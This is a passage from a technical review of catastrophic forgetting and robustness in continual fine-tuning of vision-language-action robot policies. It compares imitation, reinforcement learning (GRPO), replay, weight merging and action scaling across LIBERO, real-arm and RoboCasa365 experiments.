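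$$\Delta\theta \propto \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s) \quad \text{(imitation)}$$

$$\Delta\theta \propto \hat{A}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \quad a \sim \pi_\theta \quad \text{(on-policy)}$$

$\hat{A}$ is the advantage. The algorithm in most of these experiments, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the policy make a group of attempts, often eight, and compares their rewards:

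$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

Suppose a robot can grip a cup from the left, from the right or from above, and currently does so with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Gripping from the left fails, and the other two work. If the person giving demonstrations always grips from above, imitation will push the 0.01 towards 1. Reinforcement learning will usually find the grip from the right first and settle on that. The KL divergence measures how far a new policy has moved from the old one:

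$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The KL divergence from the pretrained policy is log(1/0.01) = 4.6 for a policy that always grips from above and log(1/0.39) = 0.9 for one that always grips from the right. Both can pick up the cup, but the second has changed much less, so it has probably disturbed less of what the network had learned.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) emphasize a second reason in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. So GRPO stops changing the weights once the policy reliably succeeds at a task, whereas imitation keeps adjusting them towards the demonstration.

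This protection also limits flexibility. At a success rate of 57%, roughly where the Spatial tasks started, 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, but at 1% only 8% do. Hu and colleagues chose tasks that the policy could already do some of the time, so their results are more about improving skills than learning them from nothing. Practice is also slow. At 30 seconds per attempt, 10,240 attempts would take a real robot 85 hours.

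### LifeLong-RFT: rewards without practice

Yuan Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, avoid most of that practice with a method called LifeLong-RFT. The policy proposes several short sequences of movements for a moment in a recorded demonstration. Without having the robot carry them out, the algorithm scores each proposal on how closely it matches the demonstrated movements, with a small bonus for a valid format. GRPO then uses these scores to update the policy.

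This is partly imitation, because the reward depends on similarity to a demonstration. But the policy learns only from actions it proposed itself. Partial matches earn partial rewards, so it can learn a task it has never completed.

In each LIBERO suite, the policy learned six tasks together and then four more one by one, from only ten demonstrations each. It also replayed five demonstrations of every earlier task. The researchers trained all the weights of the same VLA model, NORA-Long, either with ordinary imitation or with LifeLong-RFT:

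| Suite | New-task success, imitation | New-task success, LifeLong-RFT | NBT, imitation | NBT, LifeLong-RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 84.8 | 96.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Spatial | 82.8 | 94.0 | 14.0 | 3.7 |
| Goal | 72.8 | 92.4 | 25.2 | 3.1 |
| LIBERO-10 | 61.0 | 74.2 | 17.3 | 12.8 |

LifeLong-RFT learned more and forgot less in every suite, so its low forgetting isn't a side effect of poor learning. On a real robot arm with four tasks, new-task success rose from 56.3% to 80.0%, and NBT, a measure of forgetting, fell from 18.3 to 6.1. The policy still forgot a fair amount on LIBERO-10. Because the method included replay, these results don't show that learning from the policy's own actions would be enough without old data.

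### Question answering, with two different outcomes

Lai and colleagues compared imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning in this setting, with the reinforcement learning method GRPO on a model that answers questions about images. The model learned seven sets of questions in turn, on subjects such as school science, geometry and medical pathology, without replay. By the end of the sequence, its score on the science questions had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1% with supervised fine-tuning, but only from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO. The final average was 60.0% for GRPO, 54.0% for supervised fine-tuning and 62.9% for joint supervised training.

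The result does not seem to depend on the penalty that GRPO usually places on KL divergence from an earlier version of the policy. Removing the penalty left the final average almost unchanged at 59.5%, although training became unstable and the researchers had to restart it several times. Hu and colleagues used no such penalty.

However, GRPO learned some subjects much less well than supervised fine-tuning did. On pathology, the second-to-last subject, GRPO finished at 41.3% and supervised fine-tuning at 62.2%. The supervised runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

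In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the questions were too familiar, because the datasets were two to seven years older than the model and it might have seen similar material in pretraining. They built a new sequence from five datasets released in 2025, covering medical images, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. The next table compares the average percentage points lost by the end of each study's sequence, across all its tasks. For Luo and colleagues, the loss is the average score just after learning each task minus the average score at the end.

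| Study | Model size (parameters) | Supervised | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | 7 billion | 10.4 | 2.3 | – |
| Luo and colleagues | 2 billion | 22.2 | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| Luo and colleagues | 4 billion | 22.5 | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| Luo and colleagues | 8 billion | 20.0 | – | 9.5 |

So reinforcement learning does forget, but still only about half as much as supervised fine-tuning or less. The new sequence is harder on both.

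Navigation accounted for more than half of the performance loss in the 4-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty. The model's navigation score was 46.1% after training on that task, 11.0% after training on mathematics and 15.3% at the end of the sequence. Navigation answers are lists of directions, while the other four tasks require a number or a choice from a list, so later training gave the model no practice at writing directions.

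Luo and colleagues also explain why the KL penalty can't be relied on. It keeps the policy close to its old behaviour on questions from the current task, but forgetting depends on how behaviour changes on questions from earlier tasks. The same objection applies to the argument about the cup, because a small change in how the robot grips cups doesn't guarantee a small change in how it opens drawers. But they overstate their case when they say the penalty fails. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final average from 48.5% to 52.2%, although it lowered the smallest model's average.

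The paper's remedy, Continual Policy Optimization, penalizes later changes to the weights that changed most during each task. It resembles EWC, but uses how much a weight changed as an easily computed proxy for its importance. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.7% just after learning each task and 67.3% at the end. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2% at the end.

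### Do the results conflict?

The titles of *Simple Recipe Works* and *RL Forgets!* conflict more than their data do. *Simple Recipe Works* calls VLA models "natural continual learners", which is too broad a claim for the tasks it covers. *RL Forgets!* tests only models that answer questions in text, not robots.

Task variety is probably the biggest difference. Every task in the Spatial suite is to put a black bowl on a plate, and every task in the Object suite is to put something in a basket. Practising one of these is partly practice for the others, and the policy did get better at tasks it had never practised. The navigation and chart questions have much less in common. Hu and colleagues gave Pi0 more varied kitchen tasks, such as turning on a faucet and closing a drawer, and also found no clear forgetting, but there were only four tasks and Pi0 didn't learn them well.

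The models also differed in what they could do before training. OpenVLA-OFT could already do more than half of what the Spatial and Object tasks required, while the 4-billion-parameter model answered only 3% of navigation questions correctly in one test and 21% in another. Learning a nearly new skill probably requires larger changes to the model, and that skill may be easier to lose than one learned in pretraining.

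Training length is a weaker explanation on present evidence. The robot made thousands of attempts per task, and the question sets each contain 1,400 to 8,000 training examples, but the number of examples doesn't determine how many updates a model receives. Hu and colleagues doubled the practice on the weakest task but reported only the final success rates, not how much the policy forgot.

Testing plain sequential reinforcement learning on LIBERO-Goal, which Hu and colleagues left out, would take fairly few resources and help settle the matter for robots. Each LIBERO-Goal task requires a different action in the same kitchen, and these tasks caused some of the worst forgetting in the imitation experiments with small replay buffers. LifeLong-RFT did well on them, but with replay. If plain sequential reinforcement learning also kept its skills there, starting from a policy that rarely succeeds,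 task similarity would be a much less plausible explanation for the result.

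## Whether retained robot skills survive changed conditions

A robot can keep a skill in the setting where it was trained but lose the ability to use it anywhere else. The replay experiments with Pi0 could not detect this, because they tested old tasks only under the training conditions. Hu and colleagues varied the conditions between tasks in some of their reinforcement-learning experiments, but they didn't return to a learned task and change its conditions.

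*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the Pi0 experiment with the same task order and the same 1,000 stored samples per task. It tested each checkpoint on the tasks learned so far, both under the usual conditions and with altered scenes or instructions.

### Seven changes

The altered tests come from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which contains 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, each with one of seven conditions changed. The last column below shows the average of the success rates that Ruiz and colleagues measured in the four suites just after Pi0 had learned each task. On the unaltered tasks, the average was about 0.75.

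| Condition | What changes | Success just after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 0.69 |
| Sensor noise | Blur and other image distortions | 0.54 |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor or table | 0.48 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target in a new position | 0.45 |
| Camera | Distance, position or angle of the external camera | 0.43 |
| Wording | A longer, chattier or less direct instruction | 0.34 |
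| Robot starting position | The arm's initial joint angles | 0.24 |

Changing the arm's starting position reduced performance the most. Fei and colleagues found a related weakness in other policies, several of which worked well with extra objects present but failed when the target object moved. These policies may have learned to reach for a particular location instead of identifying the target.

Small differences in these scores mean little. On LIBERO-Spatial, Pi0 scored higher under altered lighting (0.86) than under normal lighting (0.79), but the lighting tests included only four scenes for one of the ten tasks.

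### The loss that ordinary tests missed

Under the original conditions, Ruiz and colleagues confirmed that Pi0 forgets almost nothing. Under altered conditions, it forgot most of what it had been able to do. The "later" columns are rough averages for old tasks at later checkpoints, calculated from the other figures:

| | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions, just learned | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
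| Original conditions, later | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| NBT, original conditions | 0.026 | −0.005 | −0.017 | −0.036 |
| Altered conditions, just learned | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Altered conditions, later | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NBT, altered conditions | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Brittleness and forgetting contribute separately to the low scores. On Spatial, changing the conditions lowered Pi0's score by 0.27 before it had learned any other tasks, so forgetting can't explain that drop. Learning later tasks lowered the score by about another 0.44. Success often fell to around zero after only one or two more tasks.

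LIBERO-10 has the lowest NBT under altered conditions, but Pi0 did not retain its skills better there. It started at only 0.18, and success can't fall below zero. NBT also counts the last of the ten tasks as having no loss, so losing everything immediately would give about nine tenths of the starting score:

$$0.9 \times 0.18 \approx 0.16$$

That matches the measured value. The same calculation for Goal gives 0.42, which also matches, so Pi0 lost practically everything in both suites. It kept a few scattered abilities on Spatial and Object.

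### Does the task sequence cause the loss?

Replay may be why retained skills fail when conditions change, because every stored example comes from the original conditions. Training therefore corrects the policy if it starts to fail in the original kitchen, but not if it starts to fail there only when the camera is moved. Chen and colleagues' experiments with QwenVLA fit this explanation, since the policy's predictions changed far more on unstored frames than on stored ones.

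However, long training on narrow data might also ruin performance under changed conditions, even when tasks aren't learned in sequence. Ruiz and colleagues trained Pi0 for 10,000 steps per task, or 100,000 in total, and didn't compare it with a copy trained for as long on all ten tasks together.

Fei and colleagues tested a publicly available Pi0 that had been fine-tuned for LIBERO without this kind of task sequence, and it succeeded in 53.6% of the altered tests. The policy in *MemoryVLA++* (2026), trained jointly on the four suites, reached 73.1%. A policy tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) reached 80.0%, compared with 96.8% under the original conditions. So learning many LIBERO tasks doesn't by itself reduce success under altered conditions to zero. The sequence is probably an important cause of the collapse, although these policies also differ in their training data and length of training.

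### Three ways to look inside the policy

Ruiz and colleagues also examined the internal representations in Pi0's vision encoder, language model and action head, reducing each to one list of numbers per frame.

They used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure similarity across checkpoints. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two checkpoints' representations of the same frames, with one row per frame and the average of each column subtracted:

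$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

$\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each frame were represented by a single number, CKA would be the squared correlation between the checkpoints' values. A value of 1 means the frames are arranged the same way relative to one another, and lower values mean the representation has drifted.

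The vision encoder drifted only slightly more on altered scenes than on ordinary ones, with CKA differing by at most 0.02. The difference was small but consistent in the language model, and largest in the action head, where it also varied most. The researchers advise caution about the size of the difference because they recorded the ordinary frames using the final checkpoint, but the altered ones using the checkpoint from just after each task, as the final policy failed too often.

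The second measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), gives the distance between ordinary and altered conditions at a single checkpoint:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}, \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are representations from ordinary conditions, $y$ and $y'$ are from altered ones, and the bars are averages over pairs. The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for very different ones, and $\sigma$ sets the scale. The distance is about zero if frames are as similar to those from the other condition as to those from their own.

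The distance tended to grow and shrink at the same tasks and checkpoints whichever condition had changed, with average correlations between 0.67 and 0.77. Success rates on old Spatial and Object tasks followed a similar pattern. If Pi0 could still do an old task with a moved camera, it could often do it with blurred images too. Ruiz and colleagues take this as a sign of one shared problem rather than seven separate ones.

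That seems likely, but the distances are weaker evidence for it than they look, because the researchers measured them while the policy controlled the robot. A failing arm may end up in unusual positions whatever caused the failure, and this alone would make the representations less like those from a successful attempt.

### Information that the policy may misread

The third measure was a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict something from the frozen representations. Ruiz and colleagues used probes to predict the position of the gripper and of the object it had to move. They scored them with

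$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (p - \hat p)^2}{\sum (p - \bar p)^2}$$

where $p$ is the true position, $\hat p$ the prediction and $\bar p$ the average position. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

Suppose an object is at 10, 15 and 20 cm in three frames, and one internal number equals its position. A probe fitted in ordinary conditions copies that number. If a new camera angle adds 6 to the internal number, the probe predicts 16, 21 and 26 cm, and its $R^2$ drops from 1 to −1.16. The position can still be recovered exactly, because a new probe could subtract 6.

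Probes that the researchers fitted and tested in ordinary conditions were accurate. When the same probes were tested in altered conditions, the median $R^2$ for the object's position fell to −1.32 in the language model and −3.33 in the action head. New probes fitted to the altered conditions recovered much of the accuracy, but usually not all of it. Of these three cases, using the original probes in altered conditions gave the worst result in 96.6% of the comparisons for the gripper and 92.9% for the object.

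This suggests that the policy still represents where things are, but in a form its later layers no longer use correctly. Ruiz and colleagues call this misalignment. The object's position is a better test than the robot's, because Pi0 receives the robot's joint positions as a direct input.

But misalignment was so common that it probably also affected tasks Pi0 had just learned, and Pi0 often still succeeded at those under altered conditions. Misalignment could explain the later collapse only if it got worse as training went on or the policy became more sensitive to it. The percentages alone aren't enough to establish either. The researchers also acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. A stronger test would be to correct the misaligned representations inside the policy and see whether the robot could do the task again.

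### Rewording instructions during a task sequence

A policy that ignores its instructions can still pass a test that rewords them. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions on LIBERO-Object, and its performance hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, it almost never succeeded and tended to carry out the original task.

*Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (Raghavan, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that tests for both problems. A language model wrote five paraphrases of each LIBERO instruction. It also proposed instructions that change one part of the goal, such as the object or destination, and impossible instructions, such as ones naming an object missing from the scene. Automatic checks then removed many unsuitable instructions.

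The researchers trained policies on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks in sequence, using only the original instructions. All eight methods started from the same pretrained policy, which is much smaller than a large VLA model. After each task, they tested the policy on the original instructions and their paraphrases, with 20 starting scenes per instruction. They tested changed goals and impossible requests only at the end.

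The first two columns below show each task's success rate, averaged over all checkpoints since the policy learned it. The last column shows how often the final policy achieved a changed goal but not the original one. All figures are percentages, except NBT, which is in percentage points.

| Method | Original wording | Paraphrases | NBT, original wording | Changed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMPEL | 78.3 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
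| TAIL | 67.4 | 61.2 | 22.3 | 15.8 |
| IsCiL | 60.7 | 54.7 | 5.2 | 13.9 |
| Replay | 58.5 | 51.8 | 17.1 | 11.7 |
| PackNet | 53.3 | 46.9 | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| EWC | 32.8 | 27.5 | 46.2 | 6.6 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 24.6 | 19.2 | 76.5 | 4.4 |
| L2M | 7.1 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 2.8 |

DMPEL adds small expert modules and learns how to combine them. It had zero forgetting and the highest success rate on paraphrased instructions, but its success rate also dropped the most from the rewording, by 8.1 points. L2M dropped only 1.6 points because its success rate was already very low.

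With replay, the performance gap between original and reworded instructions averaged 6.7 points over the sequence but was 19.4 points at the end. DMPEL, TAIL and IsCiL also had larger gaps at the end. As with Pi0, later training hurt performance on altered tests more than the usual forgetting score would suggest. This wasn't true of every method, since PackNet's gap was only 1.2 points at the end.

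Changed goals were much harder than paraphrases. The final DMPEL policy still achieved the original goal in 44.7% of these tests. Given an impossible request, it carried out the original task 50.8% of the time. These results don't show that continual learning caused the problem, because the researchers did not run the same tests earlier in the sequence. The robot may also have failed on some changed goals because it understood the instruction but had never learned the movement.

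Rewording the instructions lowered Pi0's success rate far more in the LIBERO-Plus tests, which use harsher rewrites. Some of these add irrelevant details or replace an object's name with a description. On Goal, Pi0's success rate just after learning fell from 0.72 to 0.25.

### Other models and more varied examples

Ruiz and colleagues tested one model, with one replay method and one training run. GR00T N1.5 would be a useful next test because Huihan Liu and colleagues found that it learned LIBERO-10 much better than Pi0 did. If it also starts with higher performance under altered conditions, the experiment will have more skill to measure. Reinforcement learning is also worth testing this way, since Hu and colleagues found that it caused little forgetting without any stored examples.

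One remedy is to make the stored examples more varied. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes, which raised its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a new robot starting position rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The policy in *MemoryVLA++* improved from 73.1% to 82.7% when its training included LIBERO-Plus data.

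Neither experiment taught tasks in sequence. It would be fairly easy to repeat the Pi0 experiment, still using 1,000 samples per task but taking some from altered scenes. If the policy's information is merely misaligned, even a few such samples might help. The test should also include kinds of change missing from the buffer, since practice with moved cameras may not help with a moved arm.

Altering images artificially takes fewer resources, but it can sharply reduce success. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) trained Pi0.5 by reinforcement learning on LIBERO-Spatial in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*. The system has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Blending random photographs into the critic's images raised success under five kinds of visual change from 73.9% to 81.7%. Blending them into the actor's images as well reduced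 it to 0.1%. For GR00T N1.5, blending made no difference on average, but small shifts of the critic's images raised success from 66.0% to 76.0%. These experiments also did not involve a sequence of tasks, and each setting had only one training run.

### Merging old and new weights

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, tried a remedy that needs no varied examples. They fine-tune a policy on a new task, then average its weights with those from before:

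$$\tilde\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Training on the next task starts from the merged weights. In the two-weight network, averaging (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) gives (0.25, 0.5), the same compromise as EWC. A large pretrained network has many more ways to do both tasks, so averaging may lose less performance.

On a physical robot arm, ordinary fine-tuned policies succeeded in roughly 70–80% of attempts in the training scene but only 30–50% in altered scenes. Merging raised success in altered scenes to over 60% for putting plates in a rack and nearly 80% for wiping a whiteboard. When the robot learned the plates task first and the whiteboard task second, merging also beat fine-tuning on a mixture of new and pretraining data, on both tasks and in both kinds of scene. These results are encouraging, but two tasks are too few to rule out the collapse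 seen in Pi0 over ten.

Merging can also slow learning. In Hu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments on LIBERO-Spatial, merging reached a final success rate of 66.0%, compared with 81.2% for plain sequential fine-tuning.

Physical robots may be less fragile than the simulated results suggest. In *ATOM-Bench* (2026), policies averaged 78.3% on six tasks they already did well. The average fell to 76.7% with a new background and to 71.7% with reworded instructions. But these policies had not gone on to learn other tasks. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also reports more forgetting on real-world data than earlier work found in simulation.

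## Ten tasks on real robot arms and 125 in simulated kitchens

Most sequential tests of large robot policies use LIBERO's simulated scenes, where ten tasks often resemble one another. In May 2026, Jiarun Zhu, Hong and colleagues ran sequential tests on physical robot arms in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* A second project, RoboCasa365, also used simulation but raised the number of tasks to 125.

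### Bowls, towels and T-shirts

Zhu and colleagues used two six-jointed arms with grippers and four cameras. Five tasks need one arm: stacking bowls, hanging a cup on a rack, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. The other five need both arms: putting bread in a pot, cola cans in a box and fruit in a basket, folding a T-shirt, and packing a bag into a box and closing the lids. People steered the arms through 500 demonstrations of each one-arm task and 300 of each two-arm task, 4,000 in total. The policy was Pi0.5, a VLA model with about 2.7 billion parameters, all of which could change during training.

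The robot earned points for each step it completed. Hanging the cup had four steps: grasp it, bring it within 3 cm of a peg, make a proper attempt to hook it on, and leave it hanging. These scores aren't success rates, because a robot that never hung up a cup could still score 75.

The policy learned the one-arm tasks in sequence, and a second copy did the same with the two-arm tasks. These are the average scores at the end:

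| Method | One arm | BWT | Two arms | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 86.9 | – | 88.0 | – |
| Joint training | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| Experience replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |

Sequential fine-tuning left the robot with a score of 0 on hanging cups, while replay kept every task at 95 or above.

With replay, the policy also learned new tasks better than the separate models, scoring 11.4 points higher with one arm and 9.6 higher with two. Most of the one-arm gain comes from the towel task, on which the separate model scored only 52. All the experiments used a single random seed, so this low score may be due to chance.

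### How much to store and how often to practise

The replay ratio sets the size of the buffer as a fraction of one task's demonstrations. With 500 demonstrations per task and a ratio of 0.2, the buffer holds 100. Its size stays fixed as tasks are added, so the robot has 100 demonstrations of the first task while it learns the second, but only 25 of each of the four earlier tasks while it learns the fifth.

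The replay frequency is the probability that a training batch comes from the buffer of old data. At a frequency of 0.2, a robot that needs 4,000 steps on new data trains for 4,000 / 0.8 = 5,000 steps in all, about 1,000 of them on old data.

Zhu and colleagues varied both settings:

| Setting | Value | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| Replay ratio | 0.002 | −8.95 |
| | 0.02 | +0.25 |
| | 0.2 | +1.50 |
| Replay frequency | 0.05 | −21.1 |
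| | 0.1 | −8.75 |
| | 0.2 | +1.50 |
| | 0.5 | +8.68 |

The buffer always keeps at least one demonstration per task, so with 500 demonstrations, a ratio of 0.002 keeps exactly one per task. A ratio of 0.02 leaves two per old task by the time the robot learns its fifth task. Two demonstrations were apparently enough to prevent net forgetting, as long as the robot practised them often.

A frequency of 0.5 gave the best backward transfer (BWT) but made the policy worse at learning new tasks. Some of that +8.68 is probably late learning, because a task the robot learned badly at first has more room to improve through replay.

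### Alternating between one arm and two

The researchers then combined all ten tasks into one stream that alternated between one-arm and two-arm tasks. With the usual replay frequency of 0.2, learning a one-arm task badly damaged the older two-arm skills. One arm stays still in the one-arm demonstrations, so training on them teaches the policy not to move it.

Raising the frequency to 0.3 and drawing two-arm examples twice as often as one-arm examples mostly fixed this. Average BWT was −2.7 and forward transfer was +8.7, a good result on a far more varied sequence than any LIBERO suite. However, the team chose the new settings after seeing the old ones fail on these tasks, and hasn't shown that the new ones would work on another stream.

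### Scaling the robot's actions

Pi0.5 doesn't output joint movements directly. Engineers first rescale each action so that most values fall between −1 and 1, and the robot's software converts the policy's outputs back into movements. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, a follow-up on the same ten tasks, give the formula as

$$\tilde a = 2\,\frac{a - q_{0.01}}{q_{0.99} - q_{0.01}} - 1$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here $a$ is the original action. In some reference dataset, 1% of the actions fall below $q_{0.01}$ and 99% fall below $q_{0.99}$.

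Suppose a joint moves between −1° and 1° per step in one task, and between −5° and 5° in the next. If the software scales each range to between −1 and 1, an output of 0.5 means 0.5° in the first task and 2.5° in the second. If the software then applies the second scale to the first task, the robot's movements become five times too large, and the old skill can fail even though no weight has changed.

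The easy solution is to calculate one scale from all the tasks before training starts, but this leaks information about the future, because a robot learning its first task has no data from its tenth. Zhu and colleagues object that earlier simulated experiments did this, including Huihan Liu and colleagues' replay experiments and Hu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments. The leaked information is only a couple of numbers per joint, but it ensures that later movements will fit the scale.

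Zhu and colleagues avoided the leak by using the first task's scale throughout. Hong and colleagues tested how well that works when the tasks come in a different order. Every method below used replay, and each task's score averages ten attempts:

| Source of the scale | One arm, original order | One arm, new order | Two arms, original order | Two arms, new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 97.2 | 45.7 | 97.2 | 68.0 |
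| Each task's own data | 74.2 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 42.3 |
| Recalculated at every stage | 73.7 | 73.0 | 56.8 | 32.5 |
| Separate calibration movements | 98.4 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 92.7 |

So the excellent results from May depended on which task came first. The new one-arm order starts with pressing a button, which involves such small movements that those in later tasks measured up to 12 times the calibration scale. The robot then failed to learn later tasks properly. Its BWT was still 0.1, so it again forgot almost nothing but performed poorly.

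To set the calibration scale, people recorded eight sequences of general movements, such as reaching, pushing and rotating, without any of the objects from the tasks. The resulting scale worked in every task order. It does have to be about right, because making it 2.5 times as wide lowered the average score by about 24 points in both of the new orders. Hong and colleagues set the scale without using any task data, but their group had already published these ten tasks in May, and someone preparing a robot for unknown tasks might choose a less suitable scale.

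### Are simulated tests too easy?

Zhu and colleagues also object that LIBERO's simulated tasks are closely related, so practising one may help the robot keep the others. They add that developers often include such benchmarks in pretraining data, so a policy that seems to retain a new skill may just be reactivating an old one.

The first objection is sound, and it fits the evidence that reinforcement learning forgets more when tasks have less in common. The second objection probably explains high scores better than it explains retention, since Huihan Liu and colleagues found that Pi0 forgot almost nothing with a large replay buffer even when it started from random weights. Using a physical robot doesn't remove the problem either. Hong and colleagues note that developers pretrain VLA models on large closed datasets, so outsiders can't easily check whether the data include examples of someone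 folding a T-shirt.

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that real-world data cause more forgetting than earlier simulations suggested, but the numbers don't clearly support this. In LIBERO, the large VLA models had an NBT of 0.56 to 0.76 after sequential fine-tuning, or 0.62 to 0.84 excluding the last task, which can't show any loss. On the same scale, the real robot's losses were 0.69 and 0.81. The metrics differ slightly, and the robot got partial credit, but forgetting looks about equally severe in simulation and on the real robot. With replay, it was close to zero in both.

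### Why did joint training lose?

Joint training, which is supposed to be the upper bound, scored about 14 points below replay in both streams. Zhu and colleagues gave both methods 24,000 training steps and attribute the gap to conflicts between tasks when the policy learns them all at once. They didn't measure these conflicts or report a longer joint run, so the joint policy may just have needed more training.

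With one arm, almost the whole gap between joint training and replay comes from the button task, where joint training scored 33.3. On the other four tasks, joint training averaged 94.9 and replay 96.5. Too little practice doesn't explain the low button score well, because the joint run spent about 4,800 steps on that task, while the separate model reached 100 with 4,000.

With two arms, joint training did worse than replay on every task, which looks more like undertraining. The separate models did worse too, and they had also trained for far fewer steps in total than the replay policy. The LifeLongVLA experiment in simulation supports this reading. Yao He and colleagues continued joint training until it converged, after 40,000 steps, and it beat every sequential method on average. It still did badly on one of the ten tasks, so longer training might not improve its result on the button either.

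The comparison is useful to someone with a fixed computing budget, because replay achieved more with the same number of steps. But the result doesn't show that learning tasks in sequence is inherently better than learning them together.

### Four phases in the kitchen

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator with 365 household tasks and 2,500 kitchens modelled on homes for sale in the United States. Its lifelong-learning test uses 125 of the tasks. In the first phase, the robot learns 65 basic tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on a tap. Each later phase adds 20 tasks that combine several such skills and are longer than those in the phase before.

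The policy was GR00T N1.5, with its vision and language parts frozen. It learned each phase's tasks together, then moved on to the next phase without any replay or other protection for earlier tasks. The researchers tested every task 30 times and reported these success rates, in percent:

| | Basic tasks | 2–3 stages | 4–5 stages | 6 or more stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After phase 1 | 41.5 | | | |
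| After phase 2 | 13.9 | 24.5 | | |
| After phase 3 | 13.9 | 4.8 | 11.3 | |
| After phase 4 | 10.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |

The sum of the robot's success rates over all tasks is a rough measure of its total ability. After phase 1, the sum was 27, equivalent to doing 27 tasks perfectly. It then fell to 14, 12 and finally 9, although by the end the robot had trained on almost twice as many tasks.

The scores on new tasks could have fallen because the tasks got longer, so they don't show that the network was losing its ability to learn. A robot that gets each stage right 80% of the time will finish 64% of two-stage tasks but only 26% of six-stage ones. Testing for this loss of plasticity would require comparing the network with a fresh copy trained only on the longest tasks.

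The loss of old skills is also unsurprising, since sequential fine-tuning ruined most of the robot arm's skills after only five tasks. The 125-task experiment shows how badly training does without protection against forgetting, but it can't show whether replay would work at that scale.

### The same kitchens with replay

Zhenlin He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARE*, ran that comparison in November, using Pi0.5. In their version of replay, an eighth of each training batch came from earlier phases, and the policy also had to match a saved copy of itself on those examples. These are the success rates after phase 4:

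| Method | Basic tasks | 2–3 stages | 4–5 stages | 6 or more stages | All 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 15.0 | 10.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| CLARE | 51.8 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 27.5 |
| Replay with saved copy | 61.0 | 32.0 | 10.3 | 6.3 | 39.5 |
| SPARE | 63.5 | 33.8 | 12.7 | 8.8 | 41.4 |

Replay prevented most of the collapse. Success on the basic tasks stayed at about 61% from phase 2 to the end, but success on the tasks with 4–5 stages fell from 17.2% to 10.3% in the last phase.

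But the robot's total ability hardly grew. With replay, it was equivalent to performing about 47 tasks perfectly after phase 2, 50 after phase 3 and 49 after phase 4. The robot retained most of its ability on earlier tasks but learned little of the new ones. Replay didn't cause the poor learning, because sequential fine-tuning did no better on the longest tasks.

SPARE adds four action heads that correct the output of the policy's main head, and a router that picks one of them for each short stretch of movement. It creates another head only when the demonstrations contain unfamiliar kinds of movement, and it never created one in the kitchens. Its lead over replay is small given that it has about 50% more parameters.

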